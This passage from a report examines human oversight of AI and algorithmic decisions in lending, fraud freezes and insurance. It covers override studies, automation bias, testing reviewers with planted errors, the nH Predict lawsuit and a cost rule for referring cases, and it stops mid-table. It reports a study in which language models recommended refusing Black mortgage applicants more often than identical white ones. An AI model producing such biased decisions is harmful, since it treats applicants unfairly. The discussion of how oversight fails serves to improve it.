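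The average gain of 0.2% is less reliable than these contrasts, because Chen and colleagues had to estimate what the loans would have earned on the model's terms. They assumed that each borrower would have been as likely to default on those terms as on the actual ones. Miao Liu (2026), in a discussion of the paper, called this its most troubling assumption. Suppose the model recommends lending 100,000 yuan, the officer lends 200,000, and the borrower repays only half. The calculation assumes that the borrower would also have repaid only half of the smaller loan, so it attributes a loss of 50,000 yuan to the officer's decision. If the borrower could have repaid all of the smaller loan, the officer's decision caused the full loss of 100,000 yuan.

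The estimated gain also came mainly from larger loans. Nearly all borrowers in the sample eventually repaid their loans, so lending more would have raised the estimated profit even if the officers had no special insight.

The sample also leaves out every application that an officer refused. The lender told Chen and colleagues that officers rarely refused applicants whom the model had approved, but the paper doesn't give a number. Liu suggests counting these refusals and comparing applicants just above and just below the model's approval threshold, who should be nearly alike apart from the recommendation. The comparison would give better evidence on borderline applicants, though not on those far from the threshold.

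### When software replaced underwriters

The strongest evidence against human judgement comes from a large US car lender. From 2013 it randomly assigned each application either to a human underwriter or to software that made the whole decision. The experiment covered about 2 million applications, which led to 140,000 loans. *Rise of the Machines* (Jansen, Nguyen and Shams, 2025) found that the software's loans earned 10.2% more profit and had a 6.8% lower default rate. Profit was about 29% of the amount invested for the software's loans and 26% for the underwriters', according to 2021 slides by Jansen and colleagues.

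The underwriters did about as well as the software on simple, low-risk loans, but much worse on risky and complex ones. In this study, a loan was complex if default was hard to predict from the available data. The result contradicts the common view that lenders should automate easy cases and leave complicated ones to people. A person may struggle to combine a dozen figures about income, debts and the car, even if they are good at spotting a missing fact.

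Some of the underwriters' poor results probably came from their incentives. They were bidding against other lenders, and a low interest rate made it easier to win a loan. The lender also restricted high-risk loans worth more than 125% of the car's value, which gave underwriters who wanted to win business a reason to favour risky borrowers whose loans fell just below that limit. Among loans just below the limit, those made by people had a default rate 8 percentage points higher after three years than those made by the software. Better incentives might therefore have narrowed the gap between the underwriters and the software.

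The lender randomly assigned applications to underwriters or software, but each side's results cover only the loans it offered and borrowers accepted. The experiment fairly tests which process made more money per loan, but it doesn't show how the same borrowers would have fared under both. It also compared people with software, so it didn't test whether software that people could override would do better than software alone. An underwriter who saw the software's recommendation might have done better than either the underwriters or the software did separately.

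Khoei points out that lenders still differ widely in how much underwriting they automate. One reason to keep people involved might be that they can respond when the economy changes in ways missing from a model's training data. The car-loan experiment couldn't test this because its loans predated the COVID-19 pandemic.

Miao Liu had earlier found that a machine-learning model did better than loan officers in a study of more than 30,000 loans from a Chinese small-business lender. According to Chen and colleagues' summary, the officers used fewer of the figures they had and focused too much on the most striking ones. They also tended to assume simple relationships, such as each extra missed payment adding the same amount of risk.

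Studies outside finance have found similar results. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) analysed 370 results from 106 experiments on many kinds of task. On average, people working with AI did significantly worse than the better of the two working alone. Combinations tended to help when people were better than the AI at the task, and they did worse in decision-making than in creative work, according to MIT Sloan.

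This comparison sets a high standard. If a model alone is right in 92% of cases, an officer alone in 85% and the two together in 90%, the officer does better with the model, but a bank that already has the model loses accuracy by adding the officer. The experiments date from January 2020 to June 2023, and AI has improved a great deal since then. People are now less likely to outperform it when both have the same information, so the case for overrides depends even more on what the reviewer can find out independently.

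### Unequal treatment

An officer's discretion can also introduce prejudice. American mortgages offer a good test because lenders often consult automated underwriting systems that aren't told the applicant's race, but can still refuse applicants the systems recommend. Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo (2021) noted in a draft of their study that lenders often set tougher standards than the systems.

The final version of *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?* (Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo, 2025) used confidential data to compare lenders' refusals by race. Minority applicants had lower credit scores and more debt on average, and automated systems approved them less often. Risk factors in the data explained most of the racial gap in lenders' refusals. The remaining gap was 1 to 2 percentage points, or 10 to 20 extra refusals per 1,000 minority applicants. Bhutta and colleagues found signs that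 at least part of this remaining gap was due to risk factors that lenders had seen but the data did not include.

The study suggests that officers' discretion added less unequal treatment than earlier research had implied, but it doesn't show that discretion is harmless. The researchers told the ABA Banking Journal that the data may miss people whom lenders unfairly discouraged from applying, and that prejudice could return if regulators enforced the law less strictly. The results also show that removing discretion wouldn't close the whole gap, since the systems approve fewer minority applicants.

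*Racial Disparities in the U.S. Mortgage Market* reports that minority applicants had less access to mortgages than otherwise identical white applicants, even with the same bank and loan officer. The gap in access was smaller where lenders used automated underwriting, but the gap in borrowing costs was slightly larger. This doesn't show that automation caused the smaller gap in access, because lenders that automate may differ in other ways. Applicants who look identical in the data may also differ in ways that the loan officer can see.

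Unequal treatment can also cost the lender money. At the Asian micro-lender, where staff decided without AI, Hu and colleagues found that evaluators favoured women, partly because of beliefs about how well women repay and partly out of preference. In simulations, removing either kind of bias raised the lender's profit. The bias based on beliefs faded as evaluators saw how individual borrowers repaid, but the preference persisted.

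In an experiment at a large Asian microloan company, Lu and Zhang's *1 + 1 > 2?* found that evaluators made better decisions and showed less gender bias when they had both plenty of data and the machine's explanations.

Sometimes the AI tool itself treats applicants unequally. *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Large Language Model Mortgage Underwriting* (Bowen, Price and colleagues, 2025) tested language models on real mortgage applications, changing the applicant's race and credit score. According to Public Citizen, the models recommended refusing Black applicants more often, and charging them higher interest rates, than otherwise identical white applicants. The differences were largest for applicants with low credit scores and appeared in several generations of models from three leading companies.

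A reviewer would struggle to correct this bias through overrides, because it shows up only when someone compares two versions of the same application, and the reviewer sees just one. Each refusal may look reasonable, especially for an applicant with a low credit score. Bowen and colleagues found that simply telling the models to make unbiased decisions removed the gap in approvals and greatly reduced the gap in interest rates. Newer models may behave differently, so a lender should run the same test on the model it uses.

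### Which cases favour an override

The evidence supports both views of human discretion, but for different kinds of case:

| Case | How human judgement did | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Private company with no social media presence | Improved on the model | Costello and colleagues |
| Algorithm's reasons contradict each other | Improved on the model | Wang and colleagues |
| Interview reveals family support for the borrower | Higher estimated profit | Chen and colleagues |
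| Simple, low-risk car loan | About as well as software | Jansen and colleagues |
| Complex car loan with plenty of data | Worse than software | Jansen and colleagues |
| Officer has a personal tie or is behind on approvals | Lower estimated profit | Chen and colleagues |

The nurse's loan belongs with the first three, because the officer knew about the contract, which wasn't in the model's data. If the officer had decided that the model penalized gaps in pay too heavily, the override would have been a second opinion on data the model had already used. Both the car-loan experiment and the meta-analysis suggest that such opinions usually make decisions worse. The managers who adjusted ratings at the US commercial bank seem mostly to have offered second opinions like this.

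The officer's advantage also shrinks as lenders give their tools more information. Chen and colleagues trained a language model to sort the officers' notes by topic. The lender could do the same and feed the results into its credit model, which would then account for family support without an override. Someone would still have to interview the borrower and judge whether the borrower's son really meant to help. The officer's most valuable work may then be finding and checking the facts that the model uses to assess credit risk.

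The nurse's bank could test whether its officers' refusals help by lending to a random sample of the applicants they want to refuse. Suppose officers want to refuse 200 applicants whom the model would approve, and the bank lends to 100 of them anyway. If 12 default, the bank loses £60,000 but learns that the refusals are probably worth keeping. If only three default, it earns £30,000, which suggests that the refusals have been costing it money. But three defaults in 100 loans are consistent with a true default rate as high as 8.5%, above the 6% at which the bank breaks even, so it would need to repeat the experiment before taking away its officers' power to refuse.

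## Why reviewers leave wrong outputs in place

A bank can check a wrongful override later because it has a record of the change, but a wrong output that an officer accepts looks like any other approved case. Some reviewers accept wrong outputs because they trust the tool too much. Others suspect an error but can't correct it, or would face negative consequences for trying.

### What a reviewer needs

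Suppose a fraud model freezes a café owner's account after an unusual £4,200 deposit. The money is an insurance payout for a burst pipe, so the freeze is a mistake. The bank's procedures let a reviewer lift any freeze. To use that power well, the reviewer needs information, authority, time and an incentive, which are roughly what the OCC and FSB look for in real oversight.

A reviewer without information sees a risk score of 87 and the size of the deposit, but not the insurer's letter. Lifting the freeze would be a guess, so a sensible reviewer leaves it in place. A reviewer without authority can read the letter but has to ask a manager to lift the freeze, and the manager has a four-day backlog. The owner therefore still can't pay the staff on Friday, even though the reviewer disagrees with the output.

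A reviewer with 84 seconds for each freeze can't finish a letter that takes two minutes to read. If the bank penalises reviewers only for lifting freezes in cases that turn out to be fraud, even a reviewer who has the letter, the time to read it and the power to lift the freeze has a reason to leave it in place.

Whether reviewers lack information, authority, time or balanced incentives, the bank's records show that a person reviewed the freeze and upheld it. But each problem produces a different pattern. When reviewers lack information, their overrides are right about as often as guesses. When they lack authority, their notes disagree with the outcomes. When they lack time, they override less in the busiest hours, and when their incentives are lopsided, nearly all their overrides go in one direction. A bank that responds to all four problems with more training will probably fix only the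 lack of information.

### Automation bias and its opposite

Automation bias can lead a reviewer to follow a wrong output, such as the café owner's freeze, or to miss a problem because the tool raised no alert, as when a model scores a forged invoice as safe. Missed problems are a particular danger in human-on-the-loop systems, where nothing else prompts the person to look. The bias often starts as a reasonable habit, because if a tool has been right 199 times out of 200, checking the next output will usually be a waste of time.

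*Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) examines the legal consequences of the Act's reference to automation bias. But experiments suggest that too much trust in AI is only part of the problem.

In 2019, Ben Green and Yiling Chen recruited people online to make predictions about loans and defendants awaiting trial, with the help of an algorithm's risk score. The participants couldn't judge the accuracy of the score or of their own predictions. They didn't rely on the score more when it performed better, and they responded to it in biased ways. The participants were not loan officers, so the experiment didn't test whether professionals would do better.

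*The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025) tested 1,411 banking and human resources professionals in Italy and Germany. The study was done for the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's scientific service.

The researchers recruited 528 members of the public as applicants. In the lending task, each applicant borrowed 100 units of experimental money, worth €4.30. The loan grew to 300 units, and the applicant chose how much to repay. In the hiring task, applicants did as many sums as they could in five minutes. The researchers then trained AI models to predict who would do well. A "fair" version used age, education, income and an interview score. A "generic" version also used gender and nationality, and it favoured men strongly and Germans somewhat less strongly.

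Each professional chose between two applicants 12 times, working alone, with the fair AI, or with the generic AI. Their pay depended on how one of their chosen applicants had performed. The researchers told the professionals using the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

If automation bias had dominated, the professionals would have followed the advice closely. In fact, even when the AI preferred one applicant most strongly, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, barely more often than a coin toss would. They also followed the fair AI no more than the generic one. In the lending task, the advice hardly affected their results:

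| Group | Average repaid by applicants the professionals chose | Average repaid by applicants the AI recommended |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 109.1 units | – |
| Fair AI | 107.2 units | 114.9 units |
| Generic AI | 109.8 units | 119.8 units |

The AI's advantage may be exaggerated because the researchers trained and tested it on the same pool of applicants. Still, professionals who ignored it generally earned less than they could have.

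The AI's weak influence still changed who got chosen. Without AI, the professionals as a whole favoured women and Germans, although the bankers among them did not. The preference for women disappeared with the fair AI. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, the conference version by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, reports that the generic AI turned this preference into a bias against women, but one passage of the full report describes only a smaller bias against men. In both versions, the generic AI shifted choices towards men and away from Italians. The AI's discrimination therefore still influenced the professionals, even though they rejected much of its useful advice.

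Gaudeul and colleagues call this algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject an algorithm's advice even when it is better than one's own judgement. Participants had a few euros at stake, so a banker with a real loan file might behave differently. Still, the result is a reason not to treat frequent disagreement as a sign of good oversight. In follow-up interviews with 13 of the professionals, most put their employer's interests first and did not want to challenge its guidelines. They also asked for clearer guidance on when to override.

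### When explanations help

In this study, pluses and minuses beside each characteristic explained the AI's grades, so the professionals could see that the generic AI gave a man two pluses for his gender and a woman two minuses for hers. They still followed it as often as the fair AI. However, no group saw the AI's overall grades without these marks, so the study doesn't isolate the effect of explanations.

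*Unequal Uncertainty* (Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) cites several experiments, including Green and Chen's, in which explanations made people more likely to accept an output whether or not it was right. One of the more recent, by Sander de Jong and colleagues (2025), tested whether partial explanations could reduce this overreliance. However, loan evaluators in a study by Wang, Zhang and Lu benefited from seeing the algorithm's reasons, particularly when those reasons seemed to conflict.

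These findings are compatible if an explanation helps mainly when it has a visible flaw. A reviewer can check a reason such as "missed card payments" against the statements. A plausible reason for a wrong output may only remove the reviewer's doubts.

A firm can overlook this effect if it measures only overall accuracy. Suppose a model makes the right yes-or-no decision in 90 of 100 cases. Without explanations, a reviewer wrongly reverses nine of the 90 and corrects three of the ten mistakes, so 84 final decisions are right. With explanations, the reviewer trusts the model more, wrongly reverses only two and corrects only one, so 89 are right. If the firm employs the reviewer to catch errors, the explanations have made the oversight worse even though overall accuracy has risen.

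### Flags on uncertain cases

Another way to direct a reviewer's attention is to mark the outputs the tool is least certain about. In a legal analysis of a hypothetical lender, Sargeant and colleagues argue that this can worsen discrimination.

They measure uncertainty with entropy. If a model gives an applicant a probability of default p, the entropy is −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p). It is zero when the model is certain and reaches its maximum of one when p is 50%. A lender that sets the threshold for uncertainty at 0.88 would treat every probability between about 30% and 70% as uncertain.

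This works for a model that predicts the more likely outcome, as in the paper, but not for a bank with a strict risk limit. The nurse's 9% has an entropy of only 0.44, even though it is close to the bank's 6% limit. The bank would need to measure uncertainty around its own limit.

The lender can hide an uncertain prediction and leave the officer to decide alone, or show it with a yellow flag. Either method may affect some groups more than others, because models tend to be less certain about people with thin or patchy credit records. Hiding the prediction sends more of these people into a slower process that depends on the individual officer. A flag keeps everyone in the same process, but the outcome depends on how the officer responds. There are four possibilities:

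| Model's uncertain prediction | Officer's decision | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| High risk | Refuse | The officer defers to the model despite the flag, and any bias in the model affects the applicant |
| Low risk | Refuse | Prejudice or dislike of uncertainty costs the applicant a loan that the model supported |
| Low risk | Approve | The officer doesn't check, and the applicant later defaults |
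| High risk | Approve | The officer makes exceptions mainly for people who are already at an advantage |

Sargeant and colleagues worry most about the second case, where the flag gives the officer a reason to refuse someone the model would have approved. Such refusals can produce unequal results even if officers treat all flagged applicants alike. Suppose the model flags 200 of 1,000 applicants from a group with full credit records and 400 of 1,000 from a group with thin ones, and predicts low risk for half of those it flags. If officers refuse a fifth of these low-risk applicants out of caution, the first group loses 20 loans and the second loses 40.

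The fourth case is the most promising, because an officer may know something that a thin credit record leaves out. Sargeant and colleagues consider the evidence for this weak. They cite a 2023 study by Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang, in which most decision-makers' overrides were no better than random or favoured already advantaged people, while a small minority beat the algorithm. That study covered judges' bail decisions, though Sargeant and colleagues describe the decision-makers as lenders. Field experiments with lenders are a better guide, and their results were more mixed.

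They nevertheless conclude that flagging predictions is legally safer than hiding them. Under the UK's Equality Act, a neutral rule that puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage is unlawful unless it is a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim. A flag is easier to defend because it discards no information and sends nobody into a separate process. They leave open whether flags improve decisions. A lender could find out by showing flags to a random half of its officers and comparing how often the two groups override predictions for different kinds of applicant.

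### A disputed target at a health insurer

Firms rarely publish how they reward and discipline reviewers, but a US lawsuit may make some details public. Estate of Gene B. Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group, filed in Minnesota in November 2023, concerns nH Predict, a tool that the insurer's subsidiary naviHealth uses for members of private Medicare plans. The tool estimates, among other things, how long a patient will stay in a nursing facility after leaving hospital.

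According to HEALTH CARE un-covered's *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands*, an article in a newsletter critical of insurers, the allegation about incentives is that naviHealth's internal documents set a 2023 goal of keeping stays within 1% of the days the algorithm predicted, and that staff who missed it risked discipline.

One percent of a predicted 20-day stay is less than five hours. If the target applied to each patient, staff could hardly ever act on a doctor's opinion that someone needed three more days. If it applied to an average across patients, staff would have more room but would have to offset each longer stay with shorter ones.

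UnitedHealth Group denies that nH Predict makes coverage decisions. Its *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) states that naviHealth's roughly 2,000 care coordinators, such as nurses and physiotherapists, can approve care, but only its roughly 122 physicians can deny it. It says the physicians apply Medicare's criteria to each patient without relying on the tool. Coordinators use the tool to plan patients' discharge and to help set dates for reviewing whether they still need care, but the final schedule depends on the coordinators' clinical judgement.

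If this is accurate, it answers the charge that an algorithm replaced doctors, but not fully the one about incentives, because coordinators under pressure to match a prediction could still influence which cases reach a doctor and when.

The lawsuit is also the source of a widely repeated claim that nH Predict has a 90% error rate. That figure is the share of appealed denials that were reversed, and according to the complaint only about 0.2% of patients appealed. Those patients probably had stronger cases than most, so the 90% figure isn't an error rate for all denials.

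In February 2025 a judge dismissed most of the claims but let the contract claims proceed. Those claims depend on whether the insurer kept its written promise that clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions. The US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026), issued in March, requires UnitedHealth to hand over documents on how it evaluated, paid and disciplined the coordinators and medical directors who make recommendations on such care, along with records of its internal AI board's oversight of nH Predict. The order doesn't decide whether the allegations are true.

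Magistrate judge Elkins gave the plaintiffs until 31 December 2026 to ask for the case to proceed as a class action, and expected it to be ready for trial in about December 2027 (*Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order*, 2026). Those dates may have changed, because on 1 September 2026 the US District Court for the District of Minnesota extended one deadline and told the parties to propose new dates for others (*Scheduling Order*, 2026).

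### The case against oversight rules

Some critics think requiring human review can do harm. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2022), Ben Green surveyed 41 such policies and argued that people generally can't do what the policies expect of them. The policies then make flawed tools look acceptable, because an agency can answer any concern about errors by pointing to its reviewers. They also let agencies and suppliers avoid responsibility, since a person formally made the decision.

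Green wrote about governments, but the argument also applies to lenders. Suppose a lender's tool wrongly refuses 50 of every 1,000 applicants, and the lender responds to complaints by adding a reviewer who has 84 seconds per file. If the reviewer catches two of the 50, the other 48 still don't get their loans, but the lender can now say that a person checked each refusal. Sargeant and colleagues see a similar incentive in UK data protection law, because a firm that adds a reviewer may escape the safeguards for automated decisions even if the reviewer contributes little.

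The point about blame applies less strongly in finance. When the Citigroup trader clicked through 711 warnings, regulators fined the bank for its poor controls. But a firm may still fire the reviewer or withhold their bonus.

The main reply to Green is that firms can test whether oversight works. In The Business Times' *Human oversight in AI should be measured, not assumed*, Wei You Pan, an executive at the database company MongoDB, argued that banks should ask which risk a human checkpoint is supposed to reduce and whether it does so. Green would accept much of this, having proposed that agencies show that their form of oversight works before they adopt an algorithm. The remaining disagreement is about when to test. A bank that launches a tool and tests its reviewers a year later exposes a year's customers to any errors the reviewers missed. It could avoid this by testing reviewers on past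 cases before launch.

### How to test reviewers

Firms learn very little by asking reviewers whether they rely on a tool. Gaudeul and colleagues found no significant relationship between how much professionals said they had relied on the AI and how likely they were to follow it.

A bank can test reviewers more directly by planting errors. It takes past applications whose correct outcome it knows, attaches wrong outputs and mixes them into reviewers' ordinary work. The errors should resemble real ones, such as a yearly salary entered as monthly pay or another customer's bank statements in the file. The software must stop planted outputs from reaching customers. Reviewers should know that the bank runs such tests, but not which cases are planted. The bank should also plant some unusual outputs that are correct, because a reviewer could catch every error by reversing everything.

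Planted errors help the bank to interpret a very low override rate. Suppose reviewers at two banks each check 1,000 real outputs and override two, both correctly:

| | Bank A | Bank B |
|---|---|---|
| Override rate | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| Planted errors caught | 45 of 50 | 2 of 50 |
| Wrong outputs among the 1,000 | 2 | 50 |
| Wrong outputs left in place | 0 | 48 |

The banks can see the first two rows but not the last two. Each can estimate its number of wrong outputs by dividing its correct overrides by the share of planted errors that reviewers caught. This gives about two for Bank A (two divided by 90%) and 50 for Bank B (two divided by 4%). The second estimate is very rough, because a reviewer who catches two planted errors in 50 could have a true catch rate anywhere from 0.5% to 14%. Both estimates also assume that planted errors are about as hard to spot as real ones. But the test clearly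 shows that Bank A has a good tool and attentive reviewers, and that Bank B's low override rate does not mean its tool is good.

A third bank with Bank A's tool and Bank B's reviewers would leave very few wrong outputs in place for now, but its reviewers would probably not notice if the tool got worse.

The tests can also train reviewers. The professionals Gaudeul and colleagues interviewed were concerned that they got no feedback on whether their decisions or the AI's were correct. When a reviewer misses a planted error, the lender can tell them the same day, without waiting to see whether a loan goes bad.

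Review times can help explain the misses. Someone who approves a 12-page file in nine seconds hasn't read it. A long review is weaker evidence that the reviewer did read the file, since they may have been on the phone, so the bank should also log which documents they opened. If reviewers catch most planted errors when they take two minutes but few when they take 30 seconds, the bank probably needs to give them fewer cases.

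Managers can compare reviewers' override patterns fairly only if the bank assigns cases at random, because otherwise one reviewer may get easier files. If reviewers override 3% of outputs on average, a reviewer has about a 22% chance of overriding none in 50 cases, so that result is unremarkable. The chance of overriding none in 500 cases is less than one in a million, so a manager who sees that result should find out why. The manager should also check whether a reviewer overrides more often for some groups of customers than for others, or almost always in one direction.

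In a blind second review, another person decides the same case without seeing the tool's output or the first reviewer's decision, so the output can't influence the second reviewer. Suppose a bank does this for a random 300 of the 10,000 outputs that its reviewers accepted. The second reviewers disagree with 24 of them, and a senior panel finds that 15 of those 24 were wrong. That is 5% of the sample, which suggests that about 500 of the 10,000 outputs were wrong, though the true number could plausibly be from about 280 to 810.

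Even that range may be too low, because the panel sees only cases where people disagreed. If the tool and both reviewers accept a forged payslip, the bank will count the approval as correct. The bank can catch some of these mistakes by having the panel also examine a few cases where everyone agreed, and by calling the employer.

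## What human review costs and which decisions to refer

Saving staff time is a main reason firms buy AI, but reviewing outputs and testing the reviewers use up some of that time. A firm loses much of the saving if people check every output, but it pays for all the tool's mistakes if they check none. It can work out roughly which outputs to check if it knows how often the tool and its reviewers are wrong and what mistakes and reviews cost.

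### What automation saves

Independent measurements of the savings are scarce. The large car-loan experiment, for example, measured the profitability of the software's loans but not the staff time the lender saved. Speed is easier to observe, but underwriters still need time to review the insurer's 45-second drafts.

Banks' results seldom isolate the effect of AI. By October 2026, HSBC had cut costs by $1.9 billion, against a target of $1.5 billion a year. Its finance chief, Pam Kaur, said the savings came from "a range of places", including the removal of duplicate roles, according to LBC's *HSBC profits surge by a third as cost-cutting exceeds target*. JPMorgan's consumer unit reported at its 2025 investor day that servicing costs had fallen by nearly 30% as AI took over routine work, according to Milovanov of the IT company SoftServe. That figure is second-hand, and SoftServe sells AI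 services.

Consultants' forecasts are more optimistic. McKinsey's *Agentic AI will shake up banking, shrinking global profit pools* reports that early uses of agents cut manual work by 30% to 50%, and estimates that agents could lower banks' operating costs by 20% or more. McKinsey still expects banks' total profits to shrink, presumably because competition will force banks to pass the savings on to customers. But according to The Business Times' *Bank CEOs’ AI obsession collides with warning from watchdogs*, J.P. Gownder, an analyst at Forrester Research, told Bloomberg that productivity statistics don't yet show the boom that would let companies replace large numbers of people.

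### What review costs

The most quoted figure on the cost of review comes from McKinsey's *Where AI agents pay off*, which estimates that human oversight makes up 70% to 75% of the variable running costs of a bank's AI customer-service agent. Another 20% to 25% goes on tokens, the small units of text that AI suppliers charge for. Wei You Pan of MongoDB used the oversight figure in The Business Times to argue that too much human approval can undo the efficiency of automation. The estimate is the consultancy's own, and McKinsey doesn't name the banks behind it or show the calculation. It also leaves out fixed costs, such as cloud computing and the data scientists who maintain the agent, so oversight's share of the total cost is smaller.

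Review's share of variable cost can help a bank decide where to look for savings, but a high share doesn't show that the bank reviews too much. Suppose tokens cost £1 per task, and reviewers check 15% of tasks at £20 each. Review then costs an average of £3 per task, or 75% of the variable cost. Halving the number of reviews would cut the variable cost by three eighths, while halving the token price would cut it by an eighth. The lower token price would also raise review's share to 86%, although the bank would be spending less.

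Review also costs more as a bank grows. In one of McKinsey's examples, an agent that takes on 2,500 new customers a year costs $10,000 to $15,000, and doubling the number of customers adds only about $5,000 because the bank has already paid the fixed costs. But McKinsey expects risk and other experts to review 10% to 20% of an agent's runs when a bank takes on customers, so twice as many customers need about twice as many reviews. Automation may still be worthwhile. In McKinsey's illustration of opening an account, the cost per customer falls from $50–$150 to $10–$30, even with five to seven agents and two to four human teams overseeing them.

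### Job cuts and the EBA's warning

Some banks plan to take part of the saving by employing fewer people. In March 2026, Bloomberg reported that HSBC was considering cutting about 20,000 jobs, roughly a tenth of its workforce, over several years. Business Standard's *HSBC considers 20,000 job cuts as AI drives overhaul of operations* reported that the cuts could lower annual expenses by 5% to 6%, but that HSBC had made no final decision. According to Outlook Business' *HSBC Considers to Cut 10% Workforce in Multi-Year AI Overhaul*, Kaur saw scope for AI in customer service, identity checks and transaction monitoring. In October, *KI-Hammer bei HSBC* (2026) reported that the bank wanted to cut up to 70% of adviser posts in its UK wealth business. Kaur declined to comment on reports of cuts there, and said that human judgement and accountability had to stay at the core of the bank's use of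 AI.

On 19 May 2026, Standard Chartered announced that it would remove at least 15% of its corporate function roles by 2030, or more than 7,000 jobs according to CNA's *StanChart to cut more than 7,000 jobs*. Its chief executive, Bill Winters, said in November that automation had removed about 25,000 roles in 11 years and that the bank had replaced them with others, according to 凤凰网's *渣打CEO回应AI失业潮* (2026). Barclays is cutting about 5,000 jobs this year, around 60% of them in support functions such as software development (The Standard's *Barclays to slash 5,000 jobs in AI-powered cost-cutting drive*).

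Choudhury, Wee and Wong point out in *StanChart planning to lay off thousands of support staff amid AI push* that Standard Chartered's corporate functions include risk management and compliance. According to McKinsey, experts in such fields tend to oversee AI agents. A bank that cuts such staff could therefore have fewer reviewers just as it has more to review.

In the same week as Standard Chartered's announcement, Ruta Merkeviciute, the EBA's head of digital finance, said that when banks use AI for credit assessments, people should check the results at numerous points along a chain of AI processes instead of only at the end (Insurance Journal's *Bank CEOs’ AI Obsession Collides With Warning From Watchdogs* (2026)). Her colleague Alain Otaegui said that banks could already fully automate identity checks but needed to keep at least some human-on-the-loop oversight, The Business Times reported.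 These were remarks in an interview, so they create no new duty.

The warning makes sense because errors build up along a chain. If each of five steps is right 98% of the time and mistakes are independent, all five are right in only about 90% of cases. Early mistakes are also hard to spot in a final review. If the system misreads a yearly salary as monthly pay in the first step, every later calculation can be consistent with that mistake, so the final reviewer may see nothing wrong. Comparing the salary with a payslip straight after the first step is quicker and more reliable than looking for the mistake at the end. But five checks at £5 each on 100,000 applications would cost £2.5 million, so a bank has to choose which cases and steps to check.

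### A rule for referring cases

Suppose a lender's mistakes cost it £2,000 each on average, a review costs £30, and reviewers are wrong in 8% of the cases referred to them. If the tool has a 20% chance of being wrong about an application, accepting its output costs an average of £400 (20% of £2,000). Referring the application costs £30 for the review plus an average of £160 (8% of £2,000) for the reviewer's mistakes. The total is £190, so referral saves an average of £210.

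More generally, let *p* be the tool's chance of error, *h* the reviewer's, *L* the cost of an error and *c* the cost of a review. The lender should refer a case when

*p* × *L* > *c* + *h* × *L*, or equivalently *p* > *h* + *c*/*L*.

With these figures, the line is 8% + £30/£2,000 = 9.5%. Suppose that 12,000 of 100,000 cases lie above it, and that the tool is wrong in an average of 25% of them. In the other 88,000, the tool is wrong in 2% of cases and reviewers would be wrong in 3%. The lender has three options:

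| Policy | Cost of reviews | Cost of errors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refer nothing | £0 | £9.52 million | £9.52 million |
| Refer the 12,000 cases above the line | £0.36 million | £5.44 million | £5.80 million |
| Refer everything | £3.00 million | £7.20 million | £10.20 million |

Reviewing the 12,000 cases gains the lender £3.72 million. Reviewing the rest as well loses £4.4 million, so reviewing every case is worse than having no reviewers. Even if the extra reviews were free, the lender would lose £1.76 million, because its reviewers make more mistakes on these cases than the tool does.

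The reviewers' accuracy matters more here than their pay. Halving the cost of a review would save £180,000 on the 12,000 referred cases, while halving the reviewers' error rate would save £960,000. That error rate should be measured on the final decision, after the reviewer has seen the tool's output. If reviewers accept whatever the tool recommends, *h* equals *p*, and no referral can pay for itself. Error rates also differ between kinds of case, so a lender with good records should use more than one line. For cases where reviewers are wrong only 3% of the time, the line falls to 4.5%.

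The rule descends from the reject option, which lets a machine decline to classify a case. Chow (1957), a paper on machines that read printed characters, assigned weights to errors, rejections and correct answers. C. K. Chow then worked out the best use of the reject option in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970). *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the rule as a formula. If an error costs 1 and a rejection costs 0.2, the machine should answer only when it is more than 80% sure. The survey *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021) explains that a rejection must cost less than an error, or it would be better to accept the machine's answer every time.

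Chow's rule assigns a cost to referring a case to a person but doesn't account for the chance that the person gets it wrong. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (Alves, Leitão and colleagues, 2024) reports that later researchers objected to this and developed "learning to defer", in which the system also estimates the person's chance of error. The lender's rule combines the two ideas by including reviewers' mistakes in the cost of a referral. That cost is £190, or 9.5% of the £2,000 cost of an error.

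### When there are too few reviewers

If the lender has 12,000 cases above the line but time to review only 6,000, it should start with those that gain the most per minute of review, which may not be the ones the tool is most likely to get wrong. Referring a case with a 30% chance of a £2,000 mistake gains £410, while referring one with a 12% chance of a £20,000 mistake gains £770. But if the £20,000 case takes three times as long to review and its review costs £90, it gains about £237 per standard review slot, so the £2,000 case should go first.

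A shortage of reviewers also affects how models should be compared. Accuracy can mislead, because a fraud model that approves every payment could be 99.9% accurate and catch no fraud. *Imbalanced Classification under Capacity Constraints* (2026) proposes comparing models by how much they detect when people can review only a limited number of cases.

Each referral can also delay the cases behind it. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) includes this delay in the cost of a referral, so the line rises as the queue grows. If the delay to other applicants from one more referral costs £40, the lender's line rises from 9.5% to 11.5%.

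Delay is especially harmful when a payment goes through unless somebody stops it in time. Brazil's instant payment system, Pix, settles about 5.9 billion transfers a month, and banks can't reverse them. A scheme for recovering stolen money returned only 9% of the value of accepted claims in 2025. Banks may hold a suspicious transfer for 30 minutes by day or 60 at night. *PixSim* (Zeimarani, Khatib and colleagues, 2026) simulates this system, and any transfer that analysts haven't reviewed by the deadline goes through.

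They compared two ways of choosing which transfers to hold. A fixed rule sent every transfer above a set risk score to analysts and automatically blocked the riskiest. A queue-aware rule blocked nothing automatically and sent analysts fewer transfers when they were busy. With no intervention, victims lost about 79% of the money at stake.

| Analysts | Rule | Alerts that expired without review | Victims' money lost |
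|---|---|---|---|
| Six | Fixed | 2% | 12% |
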